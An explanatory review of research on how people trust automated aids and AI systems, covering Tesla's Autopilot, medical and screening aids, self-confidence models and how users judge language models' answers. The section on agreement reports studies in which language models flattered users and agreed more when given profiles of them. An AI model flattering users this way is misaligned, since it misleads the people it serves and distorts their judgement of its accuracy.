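### Tesla's Autopilot and the names of driving systems

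Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to supervise it at all times. Weeks before the first fatal US crash involving Autopilot, in 2016, Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested the system. According to Kahn and colleagues, he wrote in an email that he had become so comfortable that he drove past exits while absorbed in calls and messages. Half an hour or more of smooth driving might explain his behaviour, but a false belief about the system's limits cannot, because he knew that this was not how to use it.

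The driver in the fatal crash had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from the bright sky. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), later examined nearly a thousand crashes in which Autopilot was reportedly in use. Among them it found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a role, and it concluded that the design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged.

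In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million vehicles for a software update with more prominent alerts and a suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Drivers received no training, only a written summary they could skip. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the update had worked.

A system's name may contribute to such misuse. In 2019, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation that US insurers fund, asked roughly 2,000 drivers what they thought would be safe to do while using each of five systems, giving only the systems' names. For Autopilot, 48% said it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other four. But Autopilot was the most famous of the five, so news reports and online videos may have influenced the answers as much as the name did.

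The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety came closer to isolating the effect in 2020, when it had drivers use the same system under one of two invented names, "AutonoDrive" or "DriveAssist". The AutonoDrive group was more likely to overestimate what the system could do. However, the training also differed, stressing the system's abilities for the AutonoDrive group and its limits for the DriveAssist group, so the experiment measured the combined effect of name and training.

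Regulators have objected to the name itself. In December 2025, the California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" in its marketing was misleading, and threatened to suspend the company's licence to sell cars in the state. In February 2026, the department announced that Tesla had stopped using the term in its California marketing, and it did not suspend the licence.

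A Florida case centered on the system's design and warnings. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami held Tesla one-third responsible and the driver two-thirds responsible for a 2019 crash that killed a young woman, and awarded $243 million against the company. The driver had dropped his phone and was looking for it. He testified that, much like the drivers on the Swedish test track, he had expected the car to warn him and brake if there was something ahead.

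### Telling people what an AI is like

Experimenters can better isolate the effect of expectations by describing the same system in different ways. Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues did this in *Influencing Human–AI Interaction by Priming Beliefs about AI* (2023). Their 310 participants talked with a chatbot about mental health after reading that it had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives. People who believed that the chatbot cared about them rated it as more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. Fewer than half of those who had read that it was manipulative came to believe it, so participants seem to have accepted a favorable description more readily than an unfavorable one.

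The descriptions had a stronger effect when the chatbot ran on a large language model than when it followed simple rules. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest a feedback loop, in which a person who expects kindness writes more warmly, the model replies in the same tone, and the replies confirm the expectation. A person's first belief can thus change a language model's replies as well as how the person interprets them, whereas a cruise control system drives the same way whatever the driver thinks of it.

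Beliefs about ability can be just as hard to change. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same* (2024), Kloft, Welsch and colleagues told people doing a letter-recognition task that an AI system was adjusting it, but no such system existed. Participants expected to do better with the system's help, even those told it would make them do worse. Both experiments were short, and neither shows how long such beliefs last when a system's mistakes have consequences.

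### Tool or teammate

*Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?* (Matthews, Cumings and colleagues, 2026) argues that an operator may see an AI system either as an advanced tool or as a teammate with some human qualities. Which view the operator takes depends partly on the system's design, such as whether it converses, and partly on the person. That view affects what the operator counts as a failure and how they respond to it.

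Someone who sees an automated aid as a tool trusts it for its reliability and competence, and treats a disagreement with it as a technical matter. Suppose a screener judges bags mainly by the shapes of objects, while the aid gives more weight to their density. When they reach different answers from the same image, as they sometimes will, the screener can settle the matter by comparing how each weighs the evidence and checking which weighting has predicted weapons better.

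An operator who sees the system as a teammate also judges whether it is sincere and supportive. The operator may take a disagreement personally, as a sign that the system is not helping or has overstepped its role, and better data alone may not restore trust. Matthews and colleagues cite an experiment in which US Air Force fighter pilots flew a simulated mission with an automated teammate and collaborated better with it when it communicated benevolently. The danger is that a pleasant manner raises trust in a system without making it more accurate.

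Matthews and colleagues call their theory preliminary, because researchers have had few humanlike conflicts between people and AI systems to study. It is also unclear whether people forgive a teammate's errors more readily than a tool's. *Trust in the Danger Zone* raises the possibility that operators will become more forgiving as robots seem more human. But a teammate can disappoint in more ways than a tool, so operators might forgive more mistakes but be less tolerant of a bad attitude.

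That experiment also gives some direct evidence on the two mental models. Half the participants learned that the robot used physical sensors to detect threats such as weapons. The others learned that it read psychological cues such as facial expressions. Several measures of people's existing attitudes to machines predicted trust better in the second group. In both groups, people trusted the robot's verdict more when it matched the signs of danger they could see for themselves.

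## Operator skill, self-confidence and knowledge of AI

An operator's skill at a task partly determines whether following advice helps. But operators seldom know how accurate they are, so they use their self-confidence to decide whether to follow it.

People use the word "competence" for skill, self-confidence and sometimes knowledge of AI. A veteran airport screener may spot nearly every knife in X-ray images without knowing how image-recognition programs learn. A computer science student may know how these programs learn but miss most of the knives. Either may be far more confident than their record justifies.

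### Trust against self-confidence

The best-known experiments on self-confidence and automation used a simulated pasteurisation plant. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes four of them, which Lee carried out under Neville Moray. Operators could take over manually from any of the plant's three automatic controllers. Lee introduced faults and recorded whether operators chose automatic or manual control. The operators also rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control.

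Operators tended to use an automatic controller when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves, and to work by hand when the reverse was true. A statistical model based on trust, self-confidence and each operator's standing preference for automatic or manual control explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in use of the three controllers. These figures include the effect of the standing preferences as well as the gap between trust and self-confidence. In another experiment with different faults, the model again described operators' choices, and their preferences matched their general attitudes to automation.

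In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, Lee and Moray (1992) found that operators switched to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible. When disturbances impaired manual control, very few switched to automatic, and the rest continued by hand even when this led to a catastrophic failure. The operators seem to have lost trust in the machine more quickly than they lost confidence in themselves.

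### A model and an example

Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, turned this idea into equations that update trust (*T*) and self-confidence (*SC*) step by step:

- *T*(*n*) = (1 − *s*) × *T*(*n* − 1) + *s* × *A*(*n*) + noise
- *SC*(*n*) = (1 − *s*) × *SC*(*n* − 1) + *s* × *M*(*n*) + noise

Here *A* is what the operator currently believes the automation can do, *M* is what the operator believes they can do by hand, and *s* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast attitudes follow beliefs. The operator's preference for automatic control is *T* − *SC*. The operator switches to automatic control when this difference rises above a threshold and to manual control when it falls below the negative of that threshold. In between, the operator keeps the current form of control.

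Suppose two operators both start with a trust of 80 out of 100 in an automatic pump controller and have it switched on. Self-confidence stays at 55 for one and 75 for the other. The threshold is 8, *s* is 0.5, and there is no noise. A fault lowers both operators' estimate of the controller's capability to 40 for three trials, then a repair restores it to 80. Both can see how well the controller would do even while they work by hand.

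| After trial | Trust | Gap if self-confidence is 55 | Choice | Gap if self-confidence is 75 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | +25 | Automatic | +5 | Automatic |
| 1 (fault) | 60 | +5 | Automatic | −15 | Manual |
| 2 (fault) | 50 | −5 | Automatic | −25 | Manual |
| 3 (fault) | 45 | −10 | Manual | −30 | Manual |
| 4 (repaired) | 62.5 | +7.5 | Manual | −12.5 | Manual |
| 5 (repaired) | 71.3 | +16.3 | Automatic | −3.8 | Manual |
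| 6 (repaired) | 75.6 | +20.6 | Automatic | +0.6 | Manual |

The less confident operator keeps using the faulty controller for two trials too long, then works by hand for two trials after the repair. The more confident operator drops the controller at once and never returns to it, because the gap cannot rise above 5. Both operators trust the controller equally throughout. If the second operator's real ability is only 55, that self-confidence is harmful, but in the model the operator keeps working by hand unless their belief about their own ability changes.

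Operators can see how well many automatic controllers work only while the controllers are switched on. In Gao and Lee's model, an operator's belief about such a controller drifts back towards its initial value during manual control, so a low first opinion can persist after the controller is repaired.

The noise in the equations represents shifts in the operator's attention. In one of Gao and Lee's examples, if the fault is in manual control, automatic control earns 500 points and manual control loses 200. If the fault is in the automation, automatic control loses 500 points and manual control earns 200. An operator who gives an automation fault a weight of 40% values automatic control at +100 and manual control at −40. At a weight of 60%, these values become −100 and +40. A vivid memory of the last breakdown could therefore change the operator's choice even if nothing in the plant has changed.

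### How well the gap predicts use

In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) tested the idea on about 150 students in a simulated warehouse. They matched package codes while watching a truck fill up, and had three seconds to dispatch the truck once it was full. An aid signaled when to dispatch, but in every 15 trucks it missed one and gave one false alarm. After trying the task with and without the aid, students chose whether to have it for the next round, once with easy codes and once with hard ones.

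Students who never chose the aid rated their self-confidence far above their trust in it. The gap was smaller among those who chose it once and smallest among those who chose it both times. Self-confidence was also more informative than trust. Trust distinguished students who never used the aid from the others, but not those who used it once from those who used it twice.

However, the gap between self-confidence and trust did not predict the choice exactly. Self-confidence averaged about 6.4 out of 10 and trust about 5.4, yet more than half of the choices were for the aid. A 6 for self-confidence may not mean the same as a 6 for trust. Students also gave their ratings after the round in which they used or refused the aid, so the choice may have influenced the ratings.

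Self-confidence was a poor guide to skill. Students dispatched 63% of trucks on time with easy codes and 57% with hard ones, but their self-confidence hardly fell with the hard codes and they did not use the aid significantly more. Patton also cites a 2003 study by de Vries and colleagues in which people who planned routes badly by hand were no more likely than others to use an automated planner. In Patton's last experiment, how demanding people found the task influenced whether they used the aid. People seem to seek help when a task feels hard, even though they may not be doing it badly.

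High self-confidence can still be justified, as when a driver who knows the streets has a good alternative to a faulty navigation aid. In a 1997 study, Kantowitz and colleagues found that errors in a car navigation aid reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a city they knew than in one they did not.

### Blaming oneself for the aid's mistakes

Self-confidence also changes when things go wrong, perhaps for the wrong reason. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, summarise a 2022 study by Leah Chong and colleagues, who found that self-confidence was the main influence on whether people accepted an AI's advice. People often blamed themselves for bad results and entered "a vicious cycle of relying on a poorly performing AI".

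In the model, such a cycle could work as follows. Suppose an operator with trust of 60 and self-confidence of 55 follows bad advice and gets a bad result. If the operator blames the aid and trust falls to 50, the gap (trust minus self-confidence) moves from +5 to −5, which favours working alone. If the operator instead takes the blame and self-confidence falls to 45, the gap grows to +15, and the operator becomes more likely to follow the aid next time, even though the aid made the mistake.

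This is the opposite of algorithm aversion. Which reaction occurs probably depends on whether people can tell whose mistake it was. Operators who commit to an answer before seeing the advice, and later learn the truth, can check both their answer and the advice against it, while those who see only the final result of a joint decision have to guess who was wrong.

### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

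Medicine offers some of the best evidence on task skill, because researchers can compare doctors with different amounts of experience. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists sort mammograms (breast X-rays) into standard categories of suspicion. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its suggestions were correct for the first ten, then wrong for 12 of the next 40.

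| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were correct, so a hospital that looked only at these cases would miss what experience contributes. Very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones when the suggestions were wrong, though they still misjudged over half of the images. The table does not show how many images each group would have misjudged without suggestions. Inexperienced radiologists would presumably have made more mistakes alone, so not all of the difference comes from a greater readiness to follow the system.

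Comparing each person's answers before and after advice avoids this problem. In a 2025 study by Emely Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their estimates overall, but about 7% of the time, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct first judgment, so expertise evidently reduces this danger but does not remove it.

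Language models can mislead doctors in the same way. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases with recommendations from a language model. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. These doctors' average diagnostic score was 73%, compared with 85% for the other half.

All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Such training is therefore not enough to protect doctors from plausible mistakes. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the doctors would have done even worse without the training.

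### Losing skill through use

Skill protects operators from an aid's errors, but using the aid may weaken that skill, as airline pilots' lack of practice with stalls suggests. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported a possible case in medicine. Four centres in Poland had introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Doctors used it for only some examinations.

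The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The doctors were experienced, so the fall does not reflect beginners who had never learned to work without AI.

The study was observational, and the patients or the working conditions may have differed between the two periods. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill that took years to build. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the system to mark something and searched less actively when it was off. A change of habit would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but it would harm patients just as much in the meantime.

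Loss of skill also reduces the value of knowing where an aid fails. The screener in the earlier example got 91 of 100 bags right by overruling the aid only on bags full of electronics. If the screener's accuracy on those bags falls from 75% to 50%, no better than the aid's, the best possible total drops to 86, which the screener could match by always following the aid.

Operators may not notice their skill declining, because they and the aid still get good results together. Their self-confidence could then stay high, which would lead them to overrule the aid when they should not. Regular practice without the aid would maintain their skill and show them how much of it they still have.

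### Does knowing about AI help?

Knowledge of AI might help people judge when to follow a system, even on a task they are not good at. Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know nothing about AI to be wary of it, those who know a little to be overconfident and rely on it too much, and those who know a lot to rely on it about as much as they should. They drew this prediction from the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people who know a little about a subject to overestimate their understanding of it.

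The survey covered about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft within 7 or 10 seconds each. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation, apparently from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

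The researchers also combined respondents' answers about their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into an index of AI background. The predicted chance that a person would change their answer after AI advice was 20% at the bottom of the index, peaked at 25% near the average respondent's score, and fell to 16% at the top. The people most easily swayed were therefore those with a typical AI background, not a poorly informed minority.

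This pattern fits the theory, but changing an answer is not the same as automation bias, since a person who switches after correct advice has used the aid well. Respondents averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than guessing between two options, so many had good reason to take advice. The 16% figure at the top of the index shows that well-informed people switched less, but not whether they switched at the right times.

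Horowitz and Kahn offer some evidence on whether people defer to AI at the right times. They looked at people who had done poorly during practice and changed their answers in response to AI advice. Among those with little AI background, only about half of the changes were from a wrong answer to a right one, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most. This measure leaves out people who should have changed their answer but did not.

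The top of the curve is also based on only 25 respondents, who answered both knowledge questions correctly and together would have seen AI advice in about 110 rounds. One question asked respondents to select every correct statement about AI from a list. An expert might reasonably have left unticked the statement that researchers think AI could eventually emulate the human mind. Some respondents who knew a lot about AI may therefore not be among the 25.

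Skill at the task had a separate effect on whether people changed their answers after AI advice. Those who got every practice round wrong did so more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. The practice score measures skill, though Horowitz and Kahn treat it as a measure of self-confidence. The feedback would have told people how well they were doing, so it could have affected their confidence.

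In 2025, Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel reported that people with lower AI literacy were generally more receptive to AI, based on several studies and data from different countries. These people were more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe when it did something that seemed to require human qualities. Their receptivity did not come from thinking AI more capable or more ethical. The link between lower literacy and receptivity was weaker for tasks that did not seem to require human qualities.

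The two results conflict mainly at the lowest levels of knowledge, where Horowitz and Kahn found wariness and Tully and colleagues found enthusiasm. The task may partly explain this, since an AI that tells aircraft apart by their wings is unlikely to inspire awe. The outcomes also differed, because wanting to use AI is an attitude towards a whole technology, while changing an answer is a decision about one piece of advice. Neither result shows that teaching people about AI would change how they use it, because people who choose to learn about AI may differ from others in many ways.

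### West Point cadets and civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, repeated the aircraft experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, where all students learn about military technology and AI. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To see whether people accepted bad advice that they could have checked, they used only the five easier rounds, in which the identifying features were at least partly visible.

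| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Year of survey | 2022 | 2025 |
| Average score in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Average AI background (0 to 1) | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

Cadets thus followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians did. The percentages look small because they include rounds in which the advice was right. In an analysis of wrong advice alone, adjusted for age, sex, practice score, AI background and attitudes to AI, the predicted rates were 18.2% for civilians and 8.3% for cadets.

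The bottom row suggests that both groups rejected good advice equally often, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them readier to accept good advice. The counts do not support this reading. The researchers say they analysed only advice that contradicted the person's first answer, but the totals are too large for that. Each person played five easier rounds, with AI advice in four-ninths of them, which would give about 1,560 rounds for the 702 civilians and 524 for the 236 cadets. The totals in the table are close to these figures, so they must include nearly all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether or not it contradicted the first answer.

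About half of the advice was correct, or roughly 796 rounds for civilians and 258 for cadets. Most of the people counted in the bottom row had probably already given the right answer, so they had no reason to change it when the AI agreed. If the row counted only real rejections, both groups would have rejected correct advice about nine times in ten.

The published counts cannot show whether cadets were less averse than civilians to the AI's advice, because the comparison depends on how accurate their first answers were. If both groups' first answers were as accurate as during practice, correct advice contradicted cadets in about 59 rounds, and they accepted it in 29, or about half. Civilians accepted it in 78 of about 382 such rounds, or one in five. Cadets would then have been much better at using good advice. But the time limits and partly hidden features probably made first answers less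 accurate than during practice. If cadets' first answers were right only 60% of the time, they accepted about 28% of the corrections, not far from the civilians' rate.

The finding about wrong advice is sounder, but its cause is unclear. Knowledge of AI could explain it, since cadets scored nearly twice as high on it, but AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice once the analysis accounted for group membership. Skill could also explain it, because a cadet who can read the wing shapes has good reason to stand by an answer, while the civilians were close to guessing. Practice scores did not predict the errors either, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly, and the analysis covered just 870 rounds. In the much larger original survey, people with better practice scores changed their answers less.

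The two groups also answered in different years, the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. ChatGPT appeared between the surveys, and by 2025 many people had seen a chatbot confidently state something false. Kahn and colleagues argue that the task does not depend on knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. They may be right, but the data cannot separate the effect of the year from that of the academy. The civilians also came from nine countries and were 57% female, while the cadets attended a US academy and were 28% female. The analysis adjusted for sex but not for country.

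Cadets paid more attention than young civilians to what they read about the adviser. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that it had been extensively tested as when they read that testing was still under way, while the description made almost no difference to the civilians. Relying more on a well-tested adviser is sensible in real life, but in the experiment that adviser was no more accurate than the other, so relying on it more could not improve anyone's results.

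Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presents the result as evidence that training works, but Kahn and colleagues write that they cannot prove that training made the difference. To find out, researchers would have to assign some cadets to the training and others to wait for it, then give both groups the same wrong advice. Even a clear benefit might not carry over to serving soldiers. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

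## How people judge what a language model can do

Radiologists who use an aid for reading mammograms see it do the same job every day, so they can learn where it errs. A language model may draft a contract, explain a rash and add up expenses in a single conversation. Users can't test it on everything they might ask, so they have to guess from a few answers how good the others will be.

These guesses are unreliable partly because the tasks a model gets wrong are often not the ones people find difficult, and they change when the developer releases a new version. Models also write fluently whether or not they are right. The Bullshit Machines, an online course about language models, argues that this fluency leads people to overestimate the models, because until recently anything that could talk could also think. The course links this to the ELIZA effect, named after an early program that imitated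 a psychotherapist.

People also expect an AI that is good at one thing to be good at others. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

### Generalising from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people who have seen a model answer one question form expectations about how it will answer others. They call this the *human generalization function* and argue that a model is more useful when people's generalisations about it are correct.

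They imagine two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do advanced calculus but not basic calculus. With 100 questions of each kind, a user who sees that the first model can only do arithmetic uses it only for that and gets 100 right answers. A user who sees the second model solve advanced problems relies on it for everything and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The second model is at least as good on every question, but its user is worse off if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

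To find out how people actually generalise, the researchers proceeded in four steps:

1. Survey participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a certain question correctly.
2. They then saw a model's answer to a different question and could revise their estimate.
3. The researchers collected 18,972 such responses and used them to train a small language model, BERT, to predict how people's beliefs would change.
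4. They gave the questions to eight language models and compared the predicted beliefs with the models' actual results.

The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models, on subjects from law to logic puzzles. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions didn't change people's beliefs, so the researchers increasingly chose pairs that seemed likely to. Wrong answers had more influence than right ones. BERT predicted a 46% chance that people would revise their belief after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

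Some of these inferences were badly wrong. People who saw a correct answer to an economics calculation became more confident that the model could do basic arithmetic, but Meta's Llama-2 got the economics right and the arithmetic wrong. It also correctly tracked players' positions in one football puzzle but failed on another with almost the same wording.

The researchers then scored how well people's beliefs matched each model. Let *b* be the belief, from 0 to 1, that the model will answer a question correctly, and let *y* be 1 if it does and 0 if it does not:

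- Score = *y* × *b* + α × (1 − *y*) × (1 − *b*)

A model thus scores higher when people expected its right answers and doubted its wrong ones. The number α sets how much wrong answers matter. A person who cares about errors this much should use the model only when *b* is at least α ÷ (1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. Finally, the researchers divided the total by the highest possible total, so scores run from 0 to 1. The table shows four of the eight models.

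| Model | Score at 50% threshold | Score at 90% | Score at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scored best when right and wrong answers counted equally and worst at the 99% threshold. Alpaca, a small model, rose from last to first between the same two conditions. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence and therefore do worse than small models when mistakes have serious consequences.

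When α is very large, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the wrong answers, and hardly at all on how many wrong answers there were. Suppose one model gets 60 of 100 questions wrong and its user believes 60% of those wrong answers, while another gets 15 wrong and its user believes 65% of them. The first model scores higher, about 0.40 against 0.35, but its user accepts 36 wrong answers, while the second model's user accepts only about 10. The measure therefore supports the narrower claim that GPT-4's errors may have been harder to foresee than Alpaca's without doing more harm overall.

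The differences at the 99% threshold are also small, and they are based on 500 sampled pairs of questions and BERT's estimates of what people would believe. Participants saw only one answer before revising their beliefs, whereas regular users see hundreds.

### Expecting AI to find hard what people find hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people assume that problems that are hard for humans are also hard for AI. They gave 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test to people and to ChatGPT 3.5. People got 67% right and ChatGPT 82%, but ChatGPT was about as likely to fail on problems that people found easy as on those they found hard.

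Other participants predicted performance on these problems: 222 predicted how a randomly chosen person would do, and 911 predicted how ChatGPT would do. When the share of people who failed a problem was 10 points higher, estimates of success were about 6.5 points lower for a person and 3.2 points lower for ChatGPT. Participants evidently knew that ChatGPT differs from a person, but when predicting its performance they still gave about half the usual weight to how hard people found a problem, when they should have given it none.

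Participants also saw one result and revised their predictions. A failure on an easy problem lowered their expectations more than a failure on a hard one, and a success on a hard problem raised them more than a success on an easy one.

The next experiment tested whether experience corrects the mistake. Participants decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. People were right 78% of the time on easy problems and 23% of the time on hard ones, while the AI was right 66% of the time on both. Participants then chose who would do ten more problems of each kind.

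The best choice was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 55% of participants did this and 34% gave the AI all the problems. When the researchers presented the AI as a "black box", 73% made the best choice and 15% gave the AI all the problems. Participants seem to have assumed that an AI much better than people at hard problems must also be better at easy ones, and to have assumed this less often when the AI seemed less human.

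The mistake lowered scores only slightly, because giving everything to the AI meant an expected 13.2 right answers out of 20 instead of 14.4. With about 30 problems of each kind, some participants may also by chance have seen the AI do better on the easy ones. But chance should have affected both groups about equally, so it does not readily explain the difference between them.

Projection can also discourage people from using a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed current and expecting parents some failed answers from Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. All the answers were equally useless, but some were mistakes a person might make and others were stranger. For example, a chatbot asked which car seat to buy might make a humanlike mistake, such as explaining where to install one, or a stranger mistake, such as recommending baby food. Trust fell 75% more among the 454 parents who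 saw the stranger kind of mistake than among the 451 who saw the more human kind. When parents then chose between a link to the chatbot and one to parenting articles, 39% of those who saw the stranger mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Very few went on to use it (1.3% and 3.3%, or about 6 and 15 people).

Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so the results no longer show which questions current language models will get wrong. Dreyfuss and Raux present ChatGPT's scores as a sign of a deeper mismatch, not as a description of the best models. People may keep making the same kinds of inferences as models change, although the later diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues found no significant difference between easy and hard failures.

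Other recent work suggests that people misjudge how much AI helps them, even on tasks it can easily do. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), people expected AI help to save about 69 seconds on a task, and misjudged the real saving on both easier and harder tasks. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people overestimate AI's benefits on simple tasks and underestimate how often people use it for them. One of the tasks was to name an Olympic medallist, which takes less time than typing the question, so a user can correctly expect a model to succeed and still lose time by asking it.

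### Length and expressed uncertainty

Users can also judge each answer by how the model words it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the probability the model assigns to those answers being correct. Developers can read this probability from inside the model, but users normally see only the text.

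In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers measured how well people told right answers from wrong ones by calculating how often a randomly chosen right answer would receive a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Questions and model | Model's own probabilities | People's estimates |
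|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, GPT-3.5 | 75% | 59% |
| Multiple choice, PaLM 2 | 75% | 60% |
| Short answer, GPT-4o mini | 78% | 59% |

The models' probabilities thus contained useful information that was missing from their explanations. People were also overconfident about the multiple-choice answers. This may partly reflect the choice of questions, since the researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, and the models got only about half of them right. That choice does not explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, since the models' probabilities did much better on the same questions.

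In the second experiment, the researchers had the models write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", and varied the length of the explanation. With GPT-3.5, long explanations typically had 115 words and short ones 34, while a third version gave no reasons. People believed longer explanations more but were no better at telling which answers were right.

The wording of uncertainty strongly affected people's trust. They trusted answers marked "not sure" least, although the researchers had assigned the wording without regard to the model's confidence. To estimate the effect of accurate wording, Steyvers and colleagues then analysed only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's probability. In these cases, people's confidence was closer to the truth, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

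The participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, however. Most lacked the knowledge to do better than the model. They chose its answer 82% of the time, and when they chose another they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. A doctor or lawyer who reads "not sure" can look the matter up, but these participants could not. The experiment shows that honest hedging helps people judge an answer, but whether this leads to better decisions depends on what else they can consult.

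### Agreement and claims about ability

A model that agrees with its users may also seem better than it is. According to The Scholarly Kitchen (2026), a blog about academic publishing, experiments on advice about personal conflicts found that people preferred an assistant that flattered their views, and were then less willing to take responsibility or repair the conflict. People can prefer an assistant without thinking it accurate, but a user who tests a model by asking about things they already believe will count each agreement as a correct answer, even when both are wrong.

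A language model may agree with its user more as it gets more information about them. The Scholarly Kitchen describes a 2026 study that used two weeks of conversations from 38 people to compare several models with and without information about the user. The models often agreed more when they had it. A condensed profile of the user produced the largest increase for three of the five models tested, while one model showed no significant change. Two colleagues who use the same model could therefore form different impressions of it, each accurate for the replies that person receives.

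Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, cite research in which people trusted answers with references more, even when the references were irrelevant or invented. Their trust typically fell if they checked the references and found them inaccurate.

A model's answers may also include general claims about its abilities, such as that it is good at translation but poor at counting. Steyvers's results concern doubts about single answers, and do not show whether people apply these general claims to later tasks. People do adopt descriptions from others, as the users who had read about the chatbot's caring motives did. But a model's description of itself may be wrong, like any of its other answers, so it is safer to treat it as a suggestion of what to test.

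### Trust after false answers

Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, in the winter of 2024–25 to learn how people respond to false answers from ChatGPT in everyday use. Of the 187 who used such models, 68% said they had encountered *hallucinations*, plausible statements that are false. When asked how these had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a small loss and 31% a significant loss.

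People whose trust did not change may still have taken the errors into account, since some had been sceptical from the start. Only 3% expressed unrestricted trust. Others learned of the problem only when the survey showed them an example, and one of them said they now felt insecure about every answer the model had ever given.

About 11% said they adjusted their trust to what was at stake. One person trusted the information "100%" if it was acceptable to be wrong, but only 70–80% if it had to be correct. This person was probably describing how much they would rely on the model, not how accurate they thought it was, since a model does not become less accurate when the answer matters. A 75% chance of being right may be good enough for choosing a film but not for choosing a medicine, and a user can apply both standards without changing their opinion of the model.

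Ryser and colleagues see this as evidence that people calibrate their trust to the context. Their survey shows that some people try to do this, but it did not compare anyone's trust with how accurate ChatGPT was for them. More than half of those who had encountered hallucinations said they recognised them by the content's poor quality. People who rely on this sign would miss well-written errors and so could not adjust their trust to account for them.

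### Supervising AI agents

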